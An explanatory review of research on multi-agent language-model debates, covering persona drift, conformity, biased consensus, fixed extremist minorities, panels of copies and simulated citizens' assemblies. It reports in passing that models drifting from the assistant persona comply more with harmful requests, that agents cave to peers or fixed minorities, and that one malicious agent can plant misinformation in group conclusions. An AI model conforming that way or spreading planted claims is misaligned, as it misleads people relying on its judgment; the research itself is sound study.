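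Lu and colleagues then had each model hold conversations of up to 15 turns with other models playing human users. The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included demands to reflect on how they work or to describe what an experience felt like.

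This suggests how a model's conversation with itself could drift. When the two copies of Claude Opus 4 asked each other about consciousness, each was sending the kind of message that moved these other models away from the assistant persona. The way the conversation ended also fits this explanation, since Llama and Gemma both began writing in a mystical, theatrical style when Lu and colleagues artificially pushed them far along the axis.

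The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model's position in these conversations therefore seems to depend largely on the latest message, rather than drifting steadily whatever the user writes. A practical question about code would probably bring the model most of the way back to the assistant end of the axis. In a self-conversation, however, each message comes from a copy of the model instead of a user. That copy may have drifted already, which could keep both copies away from the assistant end.

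This account is still a conjecture for Claude, because Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude and used simulated users rather than two models debating. It also fits Opus 4's spirituality much better than the mutual thanks of GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which look more like exaggerated assistant politeness than a departure from it. Debates between models with downloadable weights would show whether both endings involve the same kind of drift, if researchers recorded the models' positions on the axis throughout.

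Even then, we could learn little from the axis about which values a model had taken up. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model was from the assistant, the more likely it was to comply with harmful requests (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were similarly far from the assistant, and models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

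## When larger groups agree, split or follow a determined minority

Unlike a pair, a group of 25 or 100 agents can divide into several camps or follow a few members who never change their minds. Large groups of language models usually drift toward agreement. Where opposed camps have formed, the division has mostly come from the experimenters' prompts, networks or rules for updating opinions.

### Confirmation bias on request

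In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues ran one of the first of these simulations. Ten copies of GPT-3.5 played people of different ages, jobs and politics. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim, such as that global warming is a conspiracy, and another agent read it and reacted. A separate model converted each reaction to a rating from −2 to +2. Two agents started at each of the five ratings.

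Without further instructions, the agents' opinions converged. They rejected false claims fairly firmly, with an average final rating of −1.33, but accepted true ones only mildly, at +0.52. Chuang and colleagues then prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to trust information that fits what one already believes. A weak version of the prompt made agents less likely to believe contrary information, and a strong version told them to dismiss it completely. The table shows the spread of opinions, measured by standard deviation.

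| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| End, no added prompt | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| End, weak confirmation bias | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| End, strong confirmation bias | 1.24 | 1.52 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the result of the prompts as fragmentation, but even the strong prompt left the spread about where it started or lower, whereas two equal camps at −2 and +2 would have had a spread of 2.11. The prompt therefore seems to have preserved most of the disagreement the experimenters had set up, without creating much more. The agents were prompted to dismiss contrary evidence, so the fact that they did tells us little about whether models polarise on their own.

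All of these claims also had a known answer, so the agents may have agreed simply because GPT-3.5 had learned it in training. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every part, one by one. They had 140 copies of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B discuss it in pairs.

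The agents came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship is the same or that the ship is different. Their consensus came from the agreement bias that Brockers and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, rather than from a view about ships.

### Camps that the experimenter built

In a follow-up, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) used the same puzzle but controlled who could talk to whom. They built five networks that differed in homophily, the tendency of like-minded agents to be neighbours. Low homophily helped the two sides converge because supporters often met opponents, while high homophily could keep their opinions apart. The two models they tested also behaved differently on comparable networks, so the network was not the only influence.

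The rule for updating opinions could also push agents apart. After reading an argument, an agent chose to accept, reject or ignore it. Accepting moved its opinion one step toward the other agent's, and rejecting moved it one step away. On the scale from 0 to 6, an agent at 4 that rejected an argument from an agent at 2 moved to 5. People who reject an argument often keep their opinion, so some of the polarisation in such a simulation may come from this rule and not from anything the model wrote.

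Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, let the network change during the discussion. They gave 50 agents opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After every round, each agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own original one. Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every population, including those in which every agent used an averaging equation similar to the Friedkin–Johnsen model instead of a language model. The reconnection rule produced these echo chambers even without language models, and the starting network made little difference.

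The populations of language models ended up less polarised than the populations of equations, but Jiang and colleagues argue that this had a price. They assigned each agent a cost:

*cost = sum of (own opinion − neighbour's opinion)² + 5ρ × (own opinion − original opinion)²*

Here the sum covers the five neighbours, and *ρ* is the agent's stubbornness, between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose an agent with *ρ* = 0.5 starts at −0.8 and its neighbours are all at +0.2. If it adopts their opinion, it incurs no penalty for disagreement but a penalty of 2.5 for abandoning its own. A partial compromise at about −0.13 gives the lowest total penalty, 1.7.

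Jiang and colleagues divided each population's total cost by the lowest total possible on the same network. This ratio was about five times as high for language models as for the equations, and half of the gap came from agents moving away from their original opinions. The formula assigns the same cost whether an agent yielded to a good argument or to pressure, so the result measures how much the agents yielded but not whether they should have.

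Assigned personalities can also affect whether a group divides. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network with 100 agents, using six models. The agents' prompts gave them different levels of traits such as openness and agreeableness, and the feed favoured posts by authors with similar opinions. Opinions were more spread out when personalities varied, but the agents were less segregated into camps. Agents with uniform personalities mostly agreed with one another and so mostly encountered views like their own.

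The ranking of societies by polarisation therefore depends on the measure. Making agents more open also increased polarisation in disagreeable societies but reduced it in agreeable ones. Because the prompts set the agents' personalities and the simulator provided their feed, these results describe how models behave when given particular characters in a particular setting, not a general tendency to form camps.

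### The threshold for a biased consensus

A small bias that all its members share can be enough to lead a group to a lopsided consensus, even without a special network or feed. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, ICML 2026) explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks atoms out of line. Models in a debate similarly tend to conform to one another, while randomness disrupts their agreement.

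Suppose that agents repeatedly choose between two answers, scored +1 and −1, and see one another's latest choices before choosing again. Let *m* be the average choice, so that 0 is an even split and +1 is unanimity for the first answer. Apart from chance, the average in the next round is

*next m = tanh[(λ × z × m + h) / T]*

- *h* is the initial bias, or how strongly an agent leans toward +1 before it sees any other choices.
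- *λ* is conformity, the pull of each choice the agent sees.
- *z* is the number of other agents whose choices it sees.
- *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1 and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. A small lean *m* therefore becomes roughly *(λz/T) × m* in the next round, plus the effect of the bias. If *λz/T* is below the threshold of 1, the lean fades except for what the bias sustains, and if it is above 1, the lean grows every round until almost everyone agrees.

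In an invented example, eleven agents each see the other ten, with *T* set to 1 and *h* to 0.1. Each agent alone would choose the favoured answer 55% of the time. The table shows the expected share of agents choosing that answer in each round, for two levels of conformity.

| Round | Weak conformity (λ = 0.05, λz/T = 0.5) | Strong conformity (λ = 0.2, λz/T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% |
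| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% |
| 6 | 60% | 98% |

The individual agents are equally biased in both columns. Someone testing them one at a time would find a slight preference and might reasonably ignore it.

This seems to contradict the theory from Choi and colleagues, in which debate leaves the average share of each answer unchanged. The difference is in how an agent responds to a majority. In their theory, an agent that sees a 60–40 split moves toward choosing the majority answer 60% of the time. In Okawa's equation, with strong conformity and no bias, it chooses that answer 69% of the time. Small excesses like this add up over several rounds.

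Chance also affects the outcome, especially in small groups. In the example, seven or more of the eleven agents would open with the less favoured answer about 17% of the time, and strong conformity would then usually lead the whole group to agree on it. A single unanimous group is therefore weak evidence of which answer the model prefers. Chance also makes real groups of three to ten agents change gradually from disagreement to consensus as conformity rises, instead of abruptly at the threshold.

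Okawa tested these predictions on tasks where bias is easy to measure. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano designed an investment portfolio, and the bias was the share they put into American assets. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged answers written by those two models, and the bias was a preference for their own model's answers. The groups settled on a biased choice within one or two rounds at low temperatures, but were less affected by their initial bias at higher temperatures.

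However, low temperature can produce agreement without any conformity. If *λ* is 0, *h* is 0.1 and *T* falls to 0.1, each agent chooses the favoured answer 88% of the time before seeing the others' choices. Growth in the bias after the first round is therefore much better evidence of influence than near-unanimity at the end, and Okawa's records of the debates show such growth.

The equation doesn't fit every model equally well. When Okawa estimated conformity from choices about whether a man or a woman should do a job, it was positive for DeepSeek and Llama but negative for the GPT models. An agent with negative conformity tends to choose against the majority, which should weaken a bias. This is hard to reconcile with the lock-in among GPT-4.1 Nano agents in the investment task, although those agents read full proposals rather than just lists of choices.

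Mixing models narrowed the range of outcomes somewhat. Across different levels of added bias, groups of only GPT-4.1, only Llama 3.1 405B or only DeepSeek V3 ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa's equation also predicts that a group is less likely to lock in if each agent sees fewer others, and the results from sparse networks matched this prediction.

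### A few agents that never move

Conformity also gives influence to agents that never change their position. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) put a minority that always held +2 ("strongly agree") into groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents. The ordinary agents started between −1 and +1, read everybody's opinions and reasons, and could move by at most one point in each of ten rounds. The table shows how far they moved on average.

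| Fixed agents, out of 50 | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three of the topics, the agents moved well toward agreement even without a minority, so some of the minority's apparent influence must come from a default stance or agreement bias. AI regulation gives the clearest result, since opinions hardly moved until the fixed agents were added. Berjawi and colleagues always placed the minority on the "agree" side. Placing it at −2 would show whether a minority can also move a group in the opposite direction from its own drift.

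They also compared Llama with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which ordinary agents moved by only 0.47 when there were ten fixed agents. This comparison was likely to make Llama look easier to sway, because their version of the model gave half the weight in every round to each agent's starting opinion, while Llama's prompt showed only its most recent opinion.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*. They simulated 104 agents, each with about six neighbours, in a congressional election, a financial crisis, an epidemic and a repeated game. Usually five of the agents were extremists, whose prompts fixed their answers and told them never to change. In the election, they were fanatical supporters of an outsider candidate who spread claims of fraud. The agents rated six attitudes from 1 to 7, such as their willingness to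 share unverified stories about a rigged vote.

The next table shows how far the other 99 agents moved toward the extremists' ratings in the election. Each simulation ended when ratings had nearly stopped changing, or after five rounds.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.792 | 2.716 | 2.716 (round 2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.778 | 2.834 | 2.834 (round 2) |
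| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.824 | 2.798 | 2.798 (round 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.455 | 1.001 | 0.738 (round 5) |

The published figures imply that the extremists started about 4.1 points from the population's average. Agents running on the first three models moved about two-thirds of the way toward the extremists and stayed there. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 60% of the way in the first round, then went most of the way back.

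In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Claude's agents had moved about 88% as far as the other models' agents after the first round, but only about a quarter as far by the end. A single measurement after the first round couldn't have distinguished a lasting change from a brief reaction to many alarming messages. The stopping rule causes a similar but smaller problem. The simulations with the other three models ended after two rounds, so the study would have missed any later reversal.

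Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers in Claude's answers, so safety filters don't seem to explain the reversal. They didn't test any other explanation. One possibility is that the diaries, in which each ordinary agent reflected on its latest ratings after every round, gave Claude's agents a chance to notice that their new ratings didn't fit their characters. Rerunning the election without diaries would test this. The reversal shouldn't be taken as a trait of all Claude models, since the characters played by Claude Opus 5 gave way more than any others in the debates about electric car subsidies.

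It is also unclear how much of the movement the extremists caused, because Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before the discussion and did not run the same discussion without extremists. In the financial crisis discussion, ordinary DeepSeek agents moved by 2.790 points with one extremist, 2.800 with five and 2.761 with ten. One extremist among 104 agents may be as influential as ten, but the results would also be this similar if most of the movement came from discussing a banking panic, with or without extremists.

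The repeated game included the missing control, a run without extremists. In each round, neighbours chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned nothing. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in 95.4% of their choices without extremists and 83.0% with extremists who always defected. If the 99 ordinary agents had behaved as before, adding five constant defectors would have lowered the rate only to about 91%. The rest of the fall must come from the ordinary agents, which is good evidence that a small minority changed the ordinary agents' behaviour. Defecting is a sensible response to a neighbour who always defects, though, so this doesn't show that the ordinary agents adopted the extremists' values.

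### Why 25 copies are not 25 opinions

Developers sometimes use several models as a panel, on the assumption that one will catch another's mistakes. That works only if their judgments are reasonably independent. If *n* judgments have an average correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them removes only as much random error as averaging this many independent judgments:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

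With 25 judgments and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 25/13, or about 1.9. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2.

Copies of one model can lack independence because they share the same training or because they read one another's answers. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They gave 25 agents balanced opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. The agents then either discussed the topic for ten rounds or spent ten rounds rereading only their own previous answers. Both conditions started from the same first-round texts.

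Fadel and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the agents' opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. The variance started at 0.573 on average. It fell to 0.324 without discussion and to about 0.11 with discussion, so slightly more than half of the total drop happened without any contact between the agents. The group ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons.

Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt instructed agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so some of the loss may come from agents toning down their language once that instruction was gone. The group prompts changed in the same way, so this affects the comparison with groups less than it affects the size of the solo loss.

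On average, the groups moved away from neutral, from a distance of 0.70 to 0.78, while agents working alone moved closer, to 0.60. In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that wasn't neutral ended on the same side, and in 21 of those every agent reached the same extreme. Only two discussions ended with at least seven firm agents on each side, even though 13 of the 25 agents were prompted to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs, an instruction much like the weak prompt that Chuang and colleagues had used.

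Dividing the agents into two communities with few links between them didn't produce camps either. After correction for the number of tests, the communities' opinions differed clearly in only one of 36 discussions. Unlike the groups in the networks with high homophily, each community started with a mixture of opinions, so both could drift the same way. Opinions stayed most varied in a network where agents read about six others (variance 0.165) and least varied where they read all 24 (0.075). The two networks also differ in shape, but Okawa's equation predicts that having fewer neighbours would by itself leave opinions more varied.

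Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to preserve disagreement. One separated each agent's private answer from its public one and encouraged it to trust its own view. Another made each agent start from a concern specific to its role, such as a nurse's or a shop owner's. The most effective one changed how agents read arguments:

- It hid the authors' names, merged near-identical arguments and reminded agents that the number of arguments is not a reason.
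- It brought back earlier arguments for a side that had almost disappeared.
- It asked each agent to answer twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and let its opinion move only if both answers moved in the same direction.
- It challenged agents that had stopped changing with an argument for the other side.

This method preserved more variance than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 cases. On average, it delayed the point at which groups lost half of their variance from round 2.8 to round 3.9. The variance still fell by half in 91 of the 108 discussions.

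Fadel and colleagues therefore say the method mostly delays agreement. This may understate its effect, since the number of discussions in which all non-neutral agents ended on one side fell from 53 to about 5. But some of that drop was inevitable, because a rule that blocks changes of opinion will preserve some differences. The model that scored the opinions also helped run the method, so its scores were not an independent check. These were small models from 2024, and larger ones might keep their assigned opinions for longer, as Grok's debaters did.

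### Telling the causes apart

The same final distribution of opinions can have several causes, but they respond differently when an experimenter changes the set-up.

| Cause | Usual ending | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared default stance | Agents drift to the same side in most runs | Agents working alone drift there too |
| Conformity | Near-unanimity, sometimes on different sides in different runs | Agents move more when they see more agents on one side |
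| Network or feed | Clusters that agree internally and differ from each other | The clusters disappear when the experimenter mixes up the links |
| Assigned character | Agents keep their positions, or a fixed minority pulls the others | The same model behaves differently with another prompt |

A shared default stance and conformity are the hardest to separate because most experiments start with balanced opinions, so a slight drift toward the default creates a majority, which conformity then enlarges. Both could have contributed to the rise in accepted harm when identical copies of a model discussed moral dilemmas. Pokharel and Dantu attribute the overshoot in their medical discussions to a hidden anchor, but in Okawa's equation, conformity to a majority could also push a group past its starting range.

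A better test is to start most of the agents on the side the model does not favour, so that the majority's influence and the model's own leaning work against each other. Cau and colleagues came close to this in one of their 2025 Ship of Theseus experiments. In one set of runs, they started most of the agents strongly opposed to the statement, and agreement with the statement still emerged in almost every setting. Those small models' tendency to agree with the statement seems to have been stronger than the majority's influence. Repeating the test on moral questions, with current models and with each statement also reversed, would show whether the same is true of values.

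## Models deliberating on public policy compared with human groups

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, learn about a public question, discuss it and recommend what to do. The question rarely has a correct answer. Supporters hope that people with different values will listen to one another, and that any agreement they reach will take those differences into account. Some researchers have proposed using language models in assemblies, even to speak for people who are absent. Groups of models often agree too, but they may have started with few disagreements.

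### Polite discussion among similar agents

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, introduced *DelibSim*, a simulator that tests groups of models on topics from real assemblies. Flechtner (2026) describes the results in more detail in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Groups of five agents discussed one of 12 topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform or a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, for two rounds. Each agent took a survey before and after the discussion, rating statements about the topic and ranking several policies. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, usually with the same model for the whole group. The study's 1,980 deliberations include 660 control runs, in which the agents took the survey twice without a discussion.

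A program called AQuA scored the discussions from 0 to 4 for qualities such as giving reasons and showing respect. The models averaged 2.94 and people 2.98, a gap of about a tenth of the standard deviation among people. The human score comes from a separate event, so the two groups weren't discussing the same questions. AQuA measures only how participants talk, and models that agree from the start can easily be polite and give reasons.

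To measure diversity, Flechtner treated each participant's survey answers as a list of numbers, rescaled to make the questions comparable. The distance between participants *a* and *b* is

*distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]*

The table shows the average distance between participants over all pairs. Two participants whose answers differ by one unit on each of 36 questions are 6 apart, and two whose answers differ by three units on each are 18 apart.

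| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Models told only to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| Models also told how to deliberate well | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The models' opinions spread out slightly after discussion but remained much closer together than people's. Suppose five agents rate a statement 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 before a discussion and 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 afterwards, while five people go from 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The agents' ratings are still closer together than the people's, even though the agents' have spread out and the people's have narrowed.

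The experiment's design made similar answers to the first survey likely, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. During the discussion, the copies spoke at different points and, according to Flechtner, often developed different parts of a shared position. That could make their later answers more varied without any real disagreement. Groups that mixed models started further apart, at about 9.5, but this was half the human figure.

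Human groups don't always converge either. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online events in which thousands of people discussed technology policy. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Opinions consistently converged in the control groups, whose members answered the survey twice without joining the discussions. Some of the convergence in Flechtner's human assemblies could therefore come from repeating the survey.

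Goyal and colleagues found a clearer sign of deliberation in the order of people's opinions. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the spread shrinks but the order stays the same. The order changes when some supporters and sceptics change places, even if the spread doesn't change. On 97% of questions in one event and 93% in the other, discussion changed the order more than repeating the survey did. Researchers could easily run the same test on groups of models, provided the models' opinions differed enough at the start to have a meaningful order.

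### Shared reasons without shared conclusions

Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to check whether people who think alike about an issue also want similar policies:

*index = 1 − 2 × average of |r(statements) − r(policies)|*

For each pair of participants, *r(statements)* is the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and *r(policies)* is the correlation between their policy rankings. If these correlations were 0.6 and 0.2 for every pair, the index would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Two people who disagree equally about the statements and the policies score 1, so a high score doesn't require agreement. But five identical agents would also score 1, so a high score means little without diversity.

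Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by 0.029 among models that had been told how to deliberate well. Among the models, the index rose most on the Fremantle bridge, by about 0.24, and fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models deliberate worst on ethically contested questions. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, because there were only 12 topics and no topic's result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

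In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to widen the agents' narrow range of starting views with personas, sorting real assembly members into five clusters by their views and giving each agent the outlook of one cluster. The average distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The agents' agreement about the statements then rose by 0.066, close to the human increase of 0.077. Their agreement about policies hardly changed (−0.008), while people's rose by 0.104.

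Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, but the figures show only that the reasons changed and the policy rankings didn't. The pilot exaggerated human differences. Each persona emphasised the five views that most distinguished its cluster, and some clusters contained only one person. The agents had instructions to hold their viewpoint "consistently", which could also have discouraged them from changing their policy rankings.

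### Models that start from people's opinions

A fairer comparison would give models the same starting opinions as a human group. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,788 people in groups of four, across 107 topics. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), then met the other three members one at a time. In each meeting, both people wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. After all three meetings, each person privately rated the statement again.

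The researchers then created a "digital twin" of each participant. The model received the person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post, and the four twins carried on the discussion by themselves. The table shows the average change in the spread of opinions within a group, measured by standard deviation.

| | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
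| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The private opinions of the untrained twins, language models standing in for individual participants, converged more than three times as much as people's did. For example, one participant distrusted the mainstream news as biased and owned by billionaires, and still distrusted it after the discussion. That participant's untrained twin announced "a change of heart" and moved from 1 to 6, the opposite end of the scale. After training on other groups' discussions, the twin stayed at 1.

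These twins' views converged, while those of DelibSim's agents moved slightly apart. The results are compatible because the twins began with real disagreements and so had much more room to converge than DelibSim's agents, whose views were already close.

Chuang and colleagues link the excess convergence to twins responding too strongly to their partners. When a partner's position was further away, the untrained twins moved further in that direction than people did. But a twin at 1 can only have partners at 1 or above, so if it drifts toward the middle on its own, it will seem to be following them. A default stance could have the same effect. The detailed results come from a small model released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about how much current models would converge.

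### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Agreement is also less valuable if a group reaches it by forgetting what made the question difficult. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using 1,044 news stories and 710 Reddit dilemmas that had divided human judges. They had GPT-5 split each text into "atomic facts", short statements that make sense on their own and can be checked. GPT-5 then marked as critical any fact that could influence the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the writer was wrong. The average dilemma had about 12 facts, eight of them critical.

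GPT-5 next sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each representing what one person could plausibly know. Each agent received one set of facts and an assigned answer, wrote an opening post, and revised it over three rounds after reading other agents' posts. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained. A fact counted as surviving in the group if at least one agent still mentioned it.

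Agents mentioned nearly every fact in their opening posts. The next table shows the share of critical facts that no agent mentioned after the third round. The ranges cover three arrangements, in which agents read everyone's posts or only their neighbours' posts in a tree or chain.

| Model | Reddit dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54–65% | 68–73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 35–38% |
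| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 22–23% | 28–30% |

The headline figure of up to 72% is therefore for GPT-4.1 on news stories. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models, so a general tendency to compress text may explain part of the difference.

In Wan and colleagues' test on news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all read one another's posts, compared with 19.2% in a control without peers. This is good evidence that the exchange caused most of the loss.

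The prompts probably made the loss of facts worse. The opening prompt told agents to mention all their facts, while later prompts asked for a single paragraph that kept as many as possible. The later prompts included the agents' previous posts but not the original list, so the agents had no record of a fact once it was missing from all the posts. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared list of evidence, which would be a simple way to test how much of the loss this design causes.

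In one dilemma, a couple have paid about $1,000 each for a holiday abroad, but the boyfriend's passport has expired. The writer has reminded him several times to renew it, and now plans to say nothing more and travel alone if he misses the deadline. Over the discussion, the share of facts that at least one GPT-4.1 agent mentioned fell from 100% to 40%.

One agent started with six facts and the view that the writer was wrong. By the second round, it mentioned only two of the six, plus one it had learned from the others. Wan and colleagues score individual agents with the Jaccard index, which here is two shared facts out of seven, or 28.6%. Learning a new fact lowers an agent's score, so the group figures are a better measure of what was lost in the discussion.

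In the last round, the agent decided that the writer's choice "isn't wrong", in a post that didn't mention the passport. Wan and colleagues suspect that losing the facts made the agent easier to persuade. But the agent also gave a sensible reason for its change, that repeated reminders had pushed the writer into an unhealthy role. None of the facts it dropped clearly supports the opposite verdict, so the case doesn't show that losing them caused the change.

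The final majorities also tended to match the answer the model gave when asked directly, with the full text and no assigned answer. The two agreed in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model and arrangement. Guessing between two equally likely answers would produce agreement half the time, so the models' own views had a noticeable but limited influence.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT versions. Most of that advantage probably came from including models that drop fewer facts, because groups made up of only one of these models (GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen) kept 53 to 56% on average. Wan and colleagues also found that a single malicious agent could introduce misinformation that remained in the group's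 conclusions.

### Judging a debate without an answer key

Counting the facts lost in a discussion does not measure whether participants responded to one another. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this from the agents' positions in each round, on a scale from −2 to +2. A language model also scored the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1, so that well-argued changes in position counted for more.

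Responsiveness measures how often an agent moves closer to the average position that the others held in the previous round. To detect domination, Pitre and colleagues credit an agent with influence whenever another agent moves closer to its earlier position. They then calculate

*domination = 1 − H / log A*

where *A* is the number of agents and *H* is the entropy of their shares of the influence. The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.

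A third measure, balance, is meant to detect premature convergence:

*balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2))*

Falls are decreases in the standard deviation of the agents' positions, reversals are the times the standard deviation switches between rising and falling, and *T* is the number of rounds. If the standard deviation goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the largest fall is a third of the total and balance is 0.67. If it drops from 1.6 to 0.4 in one round and stays there, balance is 0. A debate in which nobody moves gets a perfect 1, so balance is only useful alongside a measure of whether agents moved at all, such as the engagement measure that Pitre and colleagues include.

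The measures were checked against people's judgments of which debate was better in each of 60 pairs about city planning and 60 pairs about politics. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old.

| Way of choosing the better debate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Combined process measures | 70–75% |
| Score from a language model acting as judge | 56–63% |
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 51–57% |
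| Guessing | 50% |

Consensus therefore barely predicted which debate people preferred. But the human judges were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are largely the same qualities that the process measures count. The 70 to 75% figure shows that the formulas capture these qualities fairly well, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen the same standards themselves.

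Pitre and colleagues also tested the measures on exam questions. When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores ended with the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring debates. Some of this difference is built in, because agents have to change their answers to recover from a mistake, and the engagement measure counts such changes.

The measures can also make a shared default stance look like influence. If one agent starts at +1 and the others drift there by default, that agent will seem to dominate even if the others ignored it.

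### Whether models have to deliberate like people

Models could deliberate well without resembling people. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), simulated groups running on Gemini and GPT reproduced human patterns, including social biases, which are hardly an advantage if the aim is a fair decision. Groups running on Claude matched people less closely but reached more meritocratic outcomes.

This reply greatly weakens the DEBATE results. Twins that converge too much predict poorly what particular people would think, which is a serious fault if they are supposed to stand in for those people but matters much less if the models are only looking for a good policy. The reply also weakens the finding that DelibSim's groups spread out, and the evidence from Goyal and colleagues had already shown that spreading out is a poor test of deliberation.

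The narrow range of opinions is harder to dismiss, because five copies that start with nearly the same view won't test it very hard, whether or not they resemble people. Their agreement adds little to one copy's answer. Personas can supply missing views, but Flechtner's pilot provides little evidence that this alone improves the discussion.

The criticism about lost facts holds up best against the reply, because any group judging a dilemma should keep track of the relevant facts. Domination and premature convergence are less clearly problems. If one agent makes a decisive argument, the others should move toward it quickly, but the debate would then score worse on Pitre and colleagues' measures. They designed those measures for debates in which every agent represents a different interest and deserves an equal say.

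Models can also be useful without reaching agreement. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents with different backgrounds and ethical frameworks debate a policy. If they can't agree, the system reports each position and the reasons for it. The designers warn that the system is no substitute for consulting the public, and that later steps can't recover an important view if the initial list of participants leaves it out.

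## What shifts in debate say about models that give advice

Most people who ask a language model for moral advice talk to a single model, with no other model there to disagree. Debate experiments matter to them only if whatever moves a model in a debate also moves it in an ordinary conversation. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Reliable guidance should not depend on irrelevant features of the conversation.
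2. Turn order and another model's bare verdict are irrelevant features.
3. Models respond to them.
4. People who ask for advice put similar pressure on a model.
5. Therefore, a test that puts each question to a model once, in a single turn, overstates how reliable its guidance is.

The debates mainly support the claim that models respond to features such as speaking order. GPT-4.1, for example, gave way to Claude far more often when speaking second. The rest of the argument needs other evidence.

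### What should change a verdict

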